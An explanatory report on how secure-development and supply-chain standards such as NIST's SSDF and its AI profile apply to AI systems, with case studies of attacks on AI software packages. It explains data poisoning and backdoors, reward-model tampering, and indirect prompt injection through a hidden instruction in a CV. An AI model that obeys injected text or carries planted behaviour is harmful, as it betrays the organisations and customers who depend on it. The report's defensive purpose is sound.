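# Applying software supply-chain and secure-development standards to AI systems

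## What do software supply-chain standards require, and what is an AI system made of?

Software supply-chain security covers everything that goes into a program before anyone runs it. A typical product combines code from the company's own developers with free libraries that volunteers maintain and components from other vendors, and it reaches customers through download sites and automatic updates. These sources, tools and channels, and the people behind them, make up the product's supply chain. A mistake or tampering at any point in the chain can reach every customer further down.

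Governments and industry bodies publish standards for building software securely and for managing the risk in components bought from others. These standards were designed mostly for code that people write. An AI system is also software, but its central component is a trained model, whose behaviour depends on numbers computed from data. Some of the older standards apply to AI systems unchanged, and others have to be reinterpreted before anyone can follow them. Knowing how ordinary software is built and how a buyer can check it helps distinguish the two groups.

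### Building, hashing and signing

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. During this process, called the build, other tools fetch the outside libraries the code relies on (its dependencies, which often have their own dependencies) and combine everything into a package. Customers usually receive only the package, which is very hard to read. Someone who controls the build machine can therefore add code that does not appear in any source file the developers review.

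A hash is a short value computed from a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, whatever the file's length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a customer recomputes the hash and it matches the one the producer published, the customer knows that the file arrived unaltered. But an attacker who can replace a file on a download site can often replace the hash posted beside it too.

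A digital signature addresses that weakness with two linked keys. The producer keeps one private and publishes the other. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the file. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the file is harmless or that only the producer has the key.

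### SolarWinds, Executive Order 14028 and Log4Shell

According to the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds' systems and tampered with Orion, the company's network-monitoring software. The intruders first did a trial run with harmless code. From February 2020, they hid code in a file that SolarWinds later unknowingly sent out with Orion updates. This code gave them remote access to customers' machines. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the attackers then spied on a smaller group of valuable targets, including federal agencies. GAO dated the start of the campaign to September 2019, but a later GAO report moved the breach back to as early as January 2019, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response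 to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems only in November 2020.

Attackers tampered with SolarWinds' software during the build, and the update passed code signing, according to Bad.Technology's *SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Compromises 18,000 Organizations Including US Treasury*. A customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. Federal buyers were also poorly placed to catch such tampering. In a 2020 review, cited in its *Cybersecurity* (2021), GAO found that none of 23 agencies had fully adopted the recognised practices for reducing supply-chain risk.

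President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, partly because of the SolarWinds incident (Industrial Cyber, *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*). Section 4 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to issue guidance on software supply chains. The guidance had to cover separate build environments, automated checks for vulnerabilities before release, records of the provenance (origin) of code and components, and programmes through which outsiders can report flaws. It also had to cover giving buyers an attestation, which is the producer's statement that it follows secure practices, and a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of a product's components.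 The order's force came from purchasing, since it required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies follow the guidance for the software they buy.

Log4Shell, which became public seven months after Biden's order, is the best argument for the SBOM. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that records what a program is doing, and lay in a feature that a community member had contributed in 2013. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it to Log4j's maintainers on 24 November 2021, and someone else made it public before a fix was generally available. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up under the order, found that defenders lost time because nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Attackers used the flaw less than many experts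 had predicted, but the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The two cases call for different defences. An SBOM would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious code was inside one of the vendor's files. A signature on Log4j would have been valid but would not have helped, because the maintainers had published the faulty feature in good faith. The Board noted that the maintainers had an established process for vetting and testing new code, but that process did not catch the flaw.

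OMB carried out the order in *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain through Secure Software Development Practices* (2022). Agencies could use outside software only if its producer attested to following NIST's practices, or documented the gaps and a plan for closing them. Each agency could decide whether to require SBOMs. In January 2026, OMB rescinded that policy in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling its procedures "unproven and burdensome". Agencies no longer have to require attestations, but they may still ask for them and for SBOMs, and they must still keep an inventory of their software.

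### The main standards

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which NIST publishes as SP 800-218, is a list of practices for software producers. On its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, NIST sorts them into four groups:

- Prepare the Organization: get people, processes and technology ready for secure development.
- Protect the Software: keep every component safe from tampering and unauthorised access.
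- Produce Well-Secured Software: release software with as few vulnerabilities as possible.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities: find the flaws that remain after release, fix them, and prevent similar ones.

NIST published version 1.1 of the SSDF in February 2022, and its page still listed that version as final in April 2026. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision, adds practices on continuous improvement and on reliable updates. It describes the outcomes a producer should reach but leaves the methods open, so that the framework can apply to any kind of software development. It also lets producers skip practices that don't apply, such as rules about compiler settings in a project that uses no compiler. This flexibility matters for AI, for which NIST published a separate SSDF profile in July 2024.

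SP 800-161, NIST's supplier-risk guide for organisations that buy, covers choosing suppliers, setting terms for them and monitoring them after the purchase. *Appendix F* (Boyens, 2024) gives federal agencies guidance on acquiring, using and maintaining third-party software and services.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, from which an organisation selects and adapts those it needs. The controls cover human error and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks. Other standards also use the catalogue as a common reference. For example, Booth and colleagues list matching controls beside the SSDF's tasks.

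The SBOM has its own standard, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners in thirteen other countries. It describes an SBOM as a nested list of ingredients, in which components contain subcomponents. Software can check the whole list against published warnings about flaws. The 2026 edition adds a hash for each component and a signature by the SBOM's author. CISA applies these minimum elements to AI software too, but notes that such software may need more. CISA and its G7 partners set out those further elements separately in May 2026.

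The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a scale of assurance about how a package was built. Higher levels require evidence that is harder to forge. SLSA is meant to make attacks like the one on SolarWinds harder.

### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Building it starts with training data, perhaps a large share of the public web plus examples of good answers. Training code downloads and cleans the data, defines the model's structure and runs the training. Configuration files hold the settings, including how much of each source to use. In *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives the example of 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. It recommends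 cryptographic records of such settings, because an unnoticed change to the mixture would change the model.

Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. They are kept in large binary files, which different teams often store and copy between stages of development. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a badly configured storage permission could let an insider alter the weights. Changing a few weights might have no visible effect, but slightly larger changes could alter the model's behaviour drastically.

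When a customer types a question, serving software loads the weights, runs the calculation and returns the answer. The prompt also includes the bank's standing instructions, and many systems search a database for relevant documents and add those. Filters may screen the text on its way in and out. Connected tools let the model act, for instance by looking up a balance or opening a complaint. Each of these parts has its own suppliers and its own ways to fail, and some of the failures require no break-in. For example, an attacker can hide instructions to the model in a document, which the system then retrieves as it was designed to.

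### How training produces weights

A model with a single weight, w, shows the principle. It multiplies its input by w. The training data consist of one example: for the input 2, the right answer is 6. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1, which gives the answer 2. The error is measured by a loss, here the square of the difference, (2w − 6)², which comes to 16. The training code then calculates how the loss would change if w changed slightly (its slope, here −16) and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

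new w = old w − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the answer improves to 3.6. The next step brings w to 2.28 and the answer to 4.56. After enough steps w settles at 3.

The 3 came from the data, not from the code. If someone had changed the right answer in the data from 6 to 8, the same code would have arrived at 4, and reviewers would have found no fault in it. Tampering with data in this way is called poisoning. It can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

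A large language model learns in the same way, with billions of weights and vast amounts of text. At each point in the text, the right answer is the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples to shape it for its task.

Training is something like a build, in that it takes in data and code and produces a file from which the recipient can learn little about either. An engineer can usually trace a compiled instruction back to a line of source code, but what a model has learned is spread across its weights, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, and no single weight corresponds to a fact or rule that someone could look up and correct.

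### Open-weight and hosted models

The producer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone may download the file, compute its hash, study it, fine-tune it and run it on their own machines. The training data often remain private, so "open" here means less than it does for open-source software. The producer has no reliable way to recall a faulty copy once people have downloaded it.

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers, and customers send text to the model over the internet. Customers have no file to hash or scan, so they must trust the provider that the model behind a given name is the one they tested. But the provider can replace a faulty model for everyone at once. Software standards already partly address hosted services. Booth and colleagues advise customers to agree with the provider on who is responsible for each practice and how the provider will attest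 to it. OMB tells agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud platform to ask for one that covers the environment actually running.

### Seven principles to test

Most of the requirements in these standards can be summarized as seven principles, each of which is harder to apply to a trained model for a different reason.

- Code securely. AI systems still contain a great deal of ordinary code, and the existing rules were written for it.
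- Check what goes in. A conventional program can reject input of the wrong form. A model takes in free text, and before that it took in its training data.
- List components. Datasets and earlier models now belong on the list.
- Prove origin. Hashes and signatures work on a file of weights as on any other file, but they reveal nothing about the data behind it.
- Inspect before use. Scanners look for known flaws and malicious code, whereas a backdoor in a model may exist only as a pattern in its weights.
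- Repair flaws. Programmers patch a faulty line of code. A fault that came from training has no such line.
- Manage suppliers. A single model may pass from its original producer to a company that fine-tunes it and another that hosts it before the bank's customer types a question.

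## How does NIST's secure-development framework change when the product is a model?

NIST published SP 800-218A, its profile of the SSDF for AI, on 26 July 2024. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 had required the agency to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could also help someone do serious harm.

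SP 800-218A is a profile, NIST's term for the SSDF with additions for one use. It keeps the SSDF's practices and most of their wording, and adds advice on training data, model weights and training environments. It does not repeat the SSDF's general advice, so readers need both documents.

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* that AI needs adapted secure-development practices because of a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data". In a bank's older account software, code determines how the system handles what a customer types, and the customer's input does not change that code. In the bank's AI assistant, training data and even retrieved documents can determine how the system behaves, as code does. If the model producer collects customers' conversations and fine-tunes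 the next version on them, what a customer types today helps determine how the assistant behaves next year. Booth and colleagues warn that models, weights and data can form closed loops, which someone could manipulate.

### Three audiences and one table

The profile is for model producers, system producers and acquirers. For the bank's assistant, one company trains the model, a software firm builds the assistant around it, and the bank buys the result. Most of the advice concerns the model producer's work. The software firm can use the profile's vocabulary to ask the model producer about its practices, and the bank can use it to state its requirements when it buys. An organisation can also have more than one role. The profile counts fine-tuning as model development, so a bank that fine-tunes its own copy of a model needs the advice for model producers too.

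The core of the document is a table with one task in each row. Tasks belong to practices, which belong to the SSDF's four groups (PO, PS, PW and RV). PS.1.1, for example, is the first task of the first practice in PS, the group on protecting software. Each row also gives the task's priority, any advice specific to AI and, usually, pointers to other guidance.

For AI model development, NIST rates each task's priority as high, medium or low, which the SSDF itself does not do. A high-priority task is critically important to the security of model development compared with other tasks. A medium-priority task directly supports that security, and a low-priority task is useful but generally no more important than most others. NIST rates 21 tasks high, 22 medium and 5 low, and expects organisations to adjust these ratings to their own situation.

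The table also labels each piece of AI advice with a letter. The 59 marked R are recommendations, which the organisation should follow. The 16 marked C are considerations, which it should think about following, and the 11 marked N are notes, which only give information.

The distinction between recommendations and considerations matters when someone turns the profile into a contract. Task PS.1.1, on storing code securely, has high priority, but its entry on preventing all human access to model weights is only a consideration. A supplier that promised to follow every recommendation under every high-priority task would therefore not be committed to preventing that access.

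### What stays, what grows and what is new

A count of the table's 48 tasks shows how much of the SSDF carries over:

| SSDF group | No additions | Extended to AI | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | 2 | 11 | 1 | 14 |
| Protect the Software (PS) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | 5 | 11 | 3 | 19 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
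| Total | 10 | 32 | 6 | 48 |

Ten tasks in the profile have no AI-specific advice. They include securing developers' computers (PO.5.2), recording design decisions (PW.1.2) and choosing secure default settings (PW.9.1). A team that trains models can follow them much as any other software team would. However, a task without such advice can still differ from the SSDF's version. For the design review in PW.2.1, the SSDF accepts an independent reviewer, automated checks or both, but NIST reworded the task in the profile to call for both.

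Another 32 tasks come from the SSDF with added advice about AI. Some of this advice does little more than mention AI. For example, the SSDF tells producers to obtain management's commitment to secure development (PO.2.3), and the profile adds that leaders should commit to secure practices involving AI models. Other additions are substantial. The task on separating development environments (PO.5.1) gains six recommendations, and the task on secure coding (PW.5.1) now covers prompts and model outputs. For seven of the 32 tasks, the profile adds only considerations or notes, so it recommends no new action.

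Six tasks are new. Three cover monitoring development environments (PO.5.3), protecting training data (PS.1.2) and protecting weights (PS.1.3). The other three make up a new practice, PW.3, on checking data before use. Four of the six have high priority.

PW.3 refers to different practices in different NIST documents. In the first edition of the SSDF, it covered checking third-party software. NIST later merged that practice into another and retired the number, and the 2025 draft of SSDF 1.2 by Booth and colleagues still lists it as moved. In the AI profile, PW.3 covers checking data. A contract that cites PW.3 therefore has to name the document as well.

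The PS group changes most. All six of its tasks are either extended or new, and together they carry 16 of the 59 recommendations.

### From protecting code to protecting weights

PS.1 is the clearest case of an existing rule being applied to something new. In the SSDF, it says that producers should protect all forms of code from unauthorised access and tampering. Its only task is to store code according to the principle of least privilege, which gives each person and program only the access their work requires. Booth and colleagues' 2025 draft lists example measures, including keeping code in a repository that ties every change to an individual account, having the code's owner approve other people's changes, and signing the finished program.

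Some of these measures depend on people being able to read code. A code owner approves a change by reading the altered lines and judging whether they make sense, but the owner of a set of weights would see only billions of numbers replaced by others. Theft is also more rewarding, because whoever copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run without paying for the data or computing.

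In the AI profile, the practice covers "code and data", and the storage rule extends to models, weights, reward models and pipelines (the automated steps that prepare data and train models). NIST does not expect producers to keep all of these in one place or protect them the same way. This is sensible because a large model's weights would be hard to store in a repository designed for source code.

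Booth and colleagues recommend minimising direct access to models wherever producers store or run them, and permitting only indirect access to weights. A researcher with direct access can open or copy the weights file. With indirect access, the researcher sends a question or a training job to a service, which reads the weights and returns an answer or a test result. A thief with that researcher's password could misuse the model but could not simply download it. The service still needs full access to the weights, so its own security becomes critical.

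NIST also asks producers to consider preventing all human access to model weights. The same rule would be unworkable for source code, because programmers have to read what they and their colleagues write. Hardly anyone needs to look at individual weights, and automated services can load, copy and train them. But somebody has to administer those services and recover damaged files, and researchers who study a model's inner workings need some way to examine the weights. These difficulties may explain why NIST made this a consideration rather than a recommendation.

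NIST also recommends storing reward models separately from AI models and data. A reward model scores the main model's answers during training, and the training pushes the main model towards answers with higher scores. An intruder could alter the reward model for the bank's assistant so that it gave high scores to any answer that promoted a certain investment. Further training would then teach the assistant to promote that investment, even if the intruder never touched the assistant's weights or the training code. NIST does not explain the recommendation, but one benefit is that a single stolen account is less likely to give access to both the main model and the reward model used to train it.

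The new task PS.1.3 adds a similar separation between weights and training data. It also names several stronger safeguards, from which producers should choose according to the risk:

- Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key. It gives less protection on the machine that runs the model, which normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.
- Hashes and digital signatures reveal later changes to a saved file.
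- Multi-party authorization means that two or more people must approve a sensitive step, such as copying the weights to another site. It guards against a dishonest employee as well as a stolen password.
- An air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks. It suits storage and sensitive research better than a service that answers customers over the internet.

NIST also recommends continuously monitoring the integrity of the weights. Comparing them to a single fixed hash doesn't work during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step. One solution is to record a hash each time the training code saves a copy of the weights and to check it whenever a program loads that copy. This check detects changes made to the file between saving and loading, but it doesn't show that the training went as intended.

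### Why secrecy matters only for closed models

Under the recommendation on weights, producers should monitor confidentiality "for closed models only" but integrity for every model. Booth and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary code in their 2025 draft, which says that open-source code may need protection for its integrity and availability, while other code may also need protection for its confidentiality.

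A producer that has published its model's weights no longer needs to keep them confidential, but it still needs to protect their integrity by preventing unauthorised changes. Publication makes integrity more important, if anything, because many organisations may download the same file. An attacker who replaced it on the producer's download site could reach all of them at once, as the attackers did with SolarWinds' updates. The profile treats training data in the same way, with confidentiality monitoring for non-public data and integrity monitoring for all of it.

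A model can be closed at one stage and open at another. A producer that intends to publish a model's weights may want to keep them secret until it has finished testing them. Conversely, if the bank fine-tunes an open-weight model on customers' records, the new weights may reveal some of what those records contain. The bank should then protect its version as a closed model, even though anyone can download the original.

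### Protecting the places where models are trained

Producers need to protect the training environment as well as the finished weights, because an intruder there could tamper with a model before the producer signs it, as the SolarWinds intruders did with the Orion software.

NIST adds AI model training to the SSDF's examples of environments that need strong protection. Under PO.5.1, it recommends least-privilege access to training pipelines and to model registries, which store successive versions of an organisation's models. It also recommends that producers continuously monitor training activity and registry changes, keep sensitive data in approved locations, limit how heavily users can use a model during development, and check for passwords and access keys stored in plain text. NIST lists isolating code-execution environments from each other, as far as feasible, only as a consideration.

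PO.5.3 then calls for continuous monitoring of the software running in these environments. This should cover every component that hosts a model or related resources, such as its weights, settings, training data or the interface through which other programs use it. Monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity around a model passes a risk threshold.

If a new version of the bank's model appeared in the producer's registry overnight and no recorded training run could have produced it, a source code review would not reveal the problem, because the code would not have changed. A tool that compares the registry with the training records would detect the mismatch. It would probably miss an intruder who tampered with the data before a scheduled run, which is one reason the profile also covers data.

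This task is less new than it appears in the table, because the SSDF already gives continuous logging and monitoring of development environments as an optional example under PO.5.1. NIST has made it a separate, high-priority task. NIST leaves the choice of threshold to the producer, which may be difficult to get right. A threshold that is too sensitive will cause too many false alarms for staff to handle, while a lax one may let an intruder copy the weights slowly without triggering an alert.

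### Where the profile stops

The profile covers obtaining data, then designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and building it into other software. Like the SSDF, it excludes deployment and operation. For the bank, this leaves out a large part of the risk, including who may add documents to the assistant's database and what its tools may do to a live account.

Some of the advice from Booth and colleagues also applies to running a model. They recommend least privilege for models wherever they run, and logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs to detect problems (RV.1.1), which makes most sense once people are using the model. But these recommendations are isolated, and a bank that follows them will still need separate guidance on running the assistant.

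The profile addresses only cybersecurity risks. NIST refers readers to its other publications for other risks, such as privacy and bias. The profile also leaves out most of data management, apart from keeping the data secure.

The profile also lacks practical detail. The SSDF illustrates its tasks with examples of tools and methods. The profile has none of its own, although NIST was considering them for a later version. A model producer that looks up PS.1.1 in the SSDF will find examples about code repositories and signed programs. Two producers could both claim to protect their weights in proportion to the risk, one with a password and a hash, the other with an air-gapped facility and two-person approval. A buyer would have to ask each producer which protections it uses.

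Producers cannot fully apply these practices to some parts of model development. Booth and colleagues note that producers can use ordinary methods to track and reproduce the code that defines a model's structure. But the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and producers cannot fully track how they collected and processed the data or what happened during training. Booth and colleagues advise producers to apply secure practices fully where possible and as far as they can elsewhere, and to document whatever remains uncovered.

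For the bank's assistant, such a document might show that the model producer versions and signs all its training code but does not know the origin of a third of its web text. A reader can then see which assurances are missing, though the document does not make the model safer. NIST does not specifically recommend giving the document to buyers, so a bank that wants it should ask for it in the contract.

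Organisations outside government can use the profile voluntarily. Like the SSDF, it lets them leave out items that do not suit their risks or budgets. A supplier's claim to follow SP 800-218A therefore means little until the supplier lists the tasks it carries out. Both documents advise organisations to agree on who is responsible for which tasks.

The profile also creates no certificate or public register showing which companies follow it. NIST said on its project page in April 2026 that it knew of no third-party SSDF profiles. Such profiles would be other organisations' adaptations of the SSDF, so the statement is not evidence of how many model producers use NIST's own profile.

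### The profile and SSDF 1.2

In January 2025, NIST (2025) still described the profile on its project page as supporting Executive Order 14110. By April 2026, the page no longer included that description but still listed the profile as a final publication. NIST had issued the profile under its general legal responsibility for federal information security as well as in response to the order. The order's definitions still matter because the profile relies on them to identify the models it covers.

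NIST has started to revise the SSDF itself. Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 called for updated guidance on developing and delivering software securely and reliably. Booth and colleagues published the draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. In a presentation on the update, NIST promised a final version by 31 March, but in April the newest entry in its list of SSDF news was still the December draft.

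The draft numbers its new practice on reliable updates PS.4 and the one on continuous improvement PO.6. The latter contains three tasks:

- PO.6.1 is to improve development environments as new threats and tools appear. One example is adding scanners that check files from suppliers for malicious content.
- PO.6.2 is to find new processes and tools that prevent errors, such as programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaws.
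- PO.6.3 is to improve the response to vulnerabilities and periodically review earlier decisions, especially decisions to use some other safeguard instead of issuing an update.

PO.6.1 is easy to apply to AI, since a model producer can scan the models and datasets it downloads. A safer programming language would improve the software that runs the bank's assistant but not the model's weights. PO.6.3 may matter even more for models than for ordinary software. Retraining is expensive, so producers have a strong incentive to keep a flawed model and put a filter around it. A regular review would make them check whether the filter still works and whether retraining has become affordable.

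The draft of version 1.2 does not absorb the main changes in Booth and colleagues' AI profile. Its PS.1 still covers only code, and it has no tasks for protecting weights or checking training data. The profile supplements version 1.1 and has no advice on the seven new tasks in PO.6 and PS.4. In May 2026, the July 2024 edition of the profile was still current. NIST's project page listed plans for a version of the SSDF for open-source software, but not for a revision of the AI profile. Unless NIST revises the profile, model producers that adopt version 1.2 will have to work out how the new tasks apply to weights and training data.

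## Which secure-coding rules still hold inside an AI system?

Most of the bank's assistant is ordinary software. A web server receives the customer's question, libraries pass it to the model, an access key opens the account database, and a build pipeline packages each new version. The SSDF's rules on coding, dependencies and credentials apply to these parts as they would in any other program, and several documented attacks on AI developers came through them. But the old rule of keeping instructions separate from data fails once text reaches the model, because a language model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

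### Attacks on AI packages

AI developers mostly work in Python and share free packages through a public site, the Python Package Index (PyPI). A tool called pip downloads and installs a package and its dependencies.

PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, has a test version that is updated nightly. In December 2022, this version depended on torchtriton, a package hosted on PyTorch's own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name, and pip gave PyPI's copy priority. People who installed the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December therefore received the attacker's package. When loaded, the malicious package sent out system settings, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The PyTorch project renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Reserving the original name on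 PyPI beforehand would have prevented the attack.

Two years later, an attacker put malicious code into four releases of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package. The attacker got in through the software build, although TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* described the target as the company's YOLO11 model. The build reused files from a cache that the attacker had tampered with, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). For a second round of releases, the attacker used an old access token, a secret string that lets its holder publish packages. The token was probably left over from an earlier publishing method, and nobody had revoked it. The releases made victims' machines mine cryptocurrency and stayed available for over 12 hours, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues,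 2024). Building releases without a shared cache and revoking the old token would have blocked both routes.

LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface, suffered two such attacks in 2026. A compromise of Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline, exposed an access token, and on 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported that the malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), these versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

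That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were fetching the newest version. The others had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they named the exact version to install. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of its software, also relied on pinned versions and was not affected by the attack.

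LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but a second attack succeeded on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced it to a master key that the company had accidentally published in May. The key opened an internal platform for running AI agents. LiteLLM quickly removed the published file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did.

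On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents needed this token to propose code changes, but it carried the full powers of the organisation's owner, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens and later to point the release pipeline at a lookalike copy of the code. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other. Approval normally required a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish more often.

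Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release. The release's signature was therefore valid, like the one on SolarWinds' update.

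Three precautions much older than language models would have helped. Revoking the exposed key in May would have prevented the attack. A token that could only propose changes would have greatly limited what the attacker could do, and the office device would have been another obstacle.

### Protecting the people who install packages

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents, 33 minutes apart. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package. It could also request new credentials from Microsoft's cloud, so changing the stored ones was not enough to protect victims. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reported a day later that it was unclear how the attacker had obtained publishing access, so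 the case doesn't show which safeguard failed at Microsoft.

Users can still guard against attacks like this without knowing how the attacker got in. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package so that the installer rejects anything else. A lock file made before the PyTorch attack would have kept out the fake torchtriton, but one made during the attack could have recorded the attacker's hash as the correct one.

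PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages younger than, say, three days. This gives security researchers time to find malicious versions. Three days would have been long enough for both LiteLLM attacks and for Microsoft's package, but would not have protected everyone in the PyTorch case, which lasted from 25 to 30 December. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so developers need to scan for known flaws and let those fixes through.

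Package producers can replace long-lived access tokens with PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which issues short-lived credentials. It also produces attestations that link a release to the pipeline that published it. The second round of Ultralytics releases had no attestations, which helped investigators recognise that the attacker had bypassed the pipeline. But these measures protect less when an attacker controls the pipeline, as in LiteLLM's October attack.

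After the March attack, the security specialist Bruce Schneier listed SBOMs, SLSA and the free signing service Sigstore among the "really boring things" that critical libraries need (*Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, Schneier on Security, 2026). The bank could learn from an SBOM that it has LiteLLM, which it might not know because other AI packages can install it as a dependency. Booth and colleagues also recommend that producers watch vulnerability databases for problems in the libraries used to build models.

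### How a database separates instructions from data

Programs query many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the bank's older software looks up customers by surname. A careless programmer might build the query by pasting the surname into the command:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE surname = 'Brown'`

The quotation marks show the database where the surname begins and ends. If the customer's name is O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the surname after the O, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. O'Brien only gets an error message, but an attacker could type a command that the database would run. This attack, called SQL injection, can let an outsider read or change an entire database.

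A parameterised query removes the problem. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE surname = ?`

The program then supplies the surname separately. The database already has the command, so it treats every character of the surname as data. The programmer does not have to predict what attackers might type, because the separation holds for any input.

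### Prompt injection

A language model has nothing like that placeholder. It receives the assistant's standing instructions, the customer's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text, and predicts each next word from the whole sequence. Developers can put labels around the documents, and training can make the model more likely to follow those labels. But the labels are part of the same text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow them.

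In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source leads a model to depart from its developer's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter meant the CV to be data, but the model may follow the sentence as an instruction. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no direct access to the recruiter's system.

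David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in a December 2025 NCSC publication that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. David C therefore considers it dangerous to assume, as many security professionals do, that the two are similar and must have similar cures. Researchers are working on detectors, on labels for untrusted text and on training models to prioritise their developers' instructions. All these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not have.

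### What input and output checks can achieve

The SSDF's task PW.5.1 calls for following secure coding practices. The AI profile by Booth and colleagues gives this task high priority and adds three recommendations. Producers should extend their coding practices to cover AI. They should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, and sanitise or drop any that cause concern. They should also encode inputs and outputs to prevent unauthorised code from running. Sanitising removes the dangerous part of a text, while encoding rewrites the text so that the next program treats it as plain text.

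Encoding a model's output works as well as it does in other software. If the assistant's answer contains web-page code, encoding makes the customer's browser display the code instead of running it. If the model suggests a search term for the account database, the developer can pass it through a parameterised query. In both cases, a conventional program receives the text and can keep instructions apart from data.

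Input validation only partly works. Ordinary code can reject a file that is too large or an account number with too many digits, but it cannot reliably recognise a sentence that will mislead the model. David C warns against using lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword a sentence in endless ways. Such lists would also block legitimate requests, such as a customer pasting in a suspicious message to ask whether it is a scam.

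Booth and colleagues write that attackers can use queries for injection-style attacks "if not sanitized properly", which suggests that proper sanitising would prevent them. David C's argument contradicts this for instructions aimed at the model. The two positions are closer than they appear, because the profile does not promise complete protection and its advice on encoding concerns code, for which encoding works. Even so, a developer could mark PW.5.1 as done and assume that prompt injection is as well controlled as SQL injection.

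### Limiting what the system may do

David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will always be open to such tricks. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can direct the model, and use ordinary code to limit what the model can do. In the worst case, the attacker effectively has direct access to all the model's tools.

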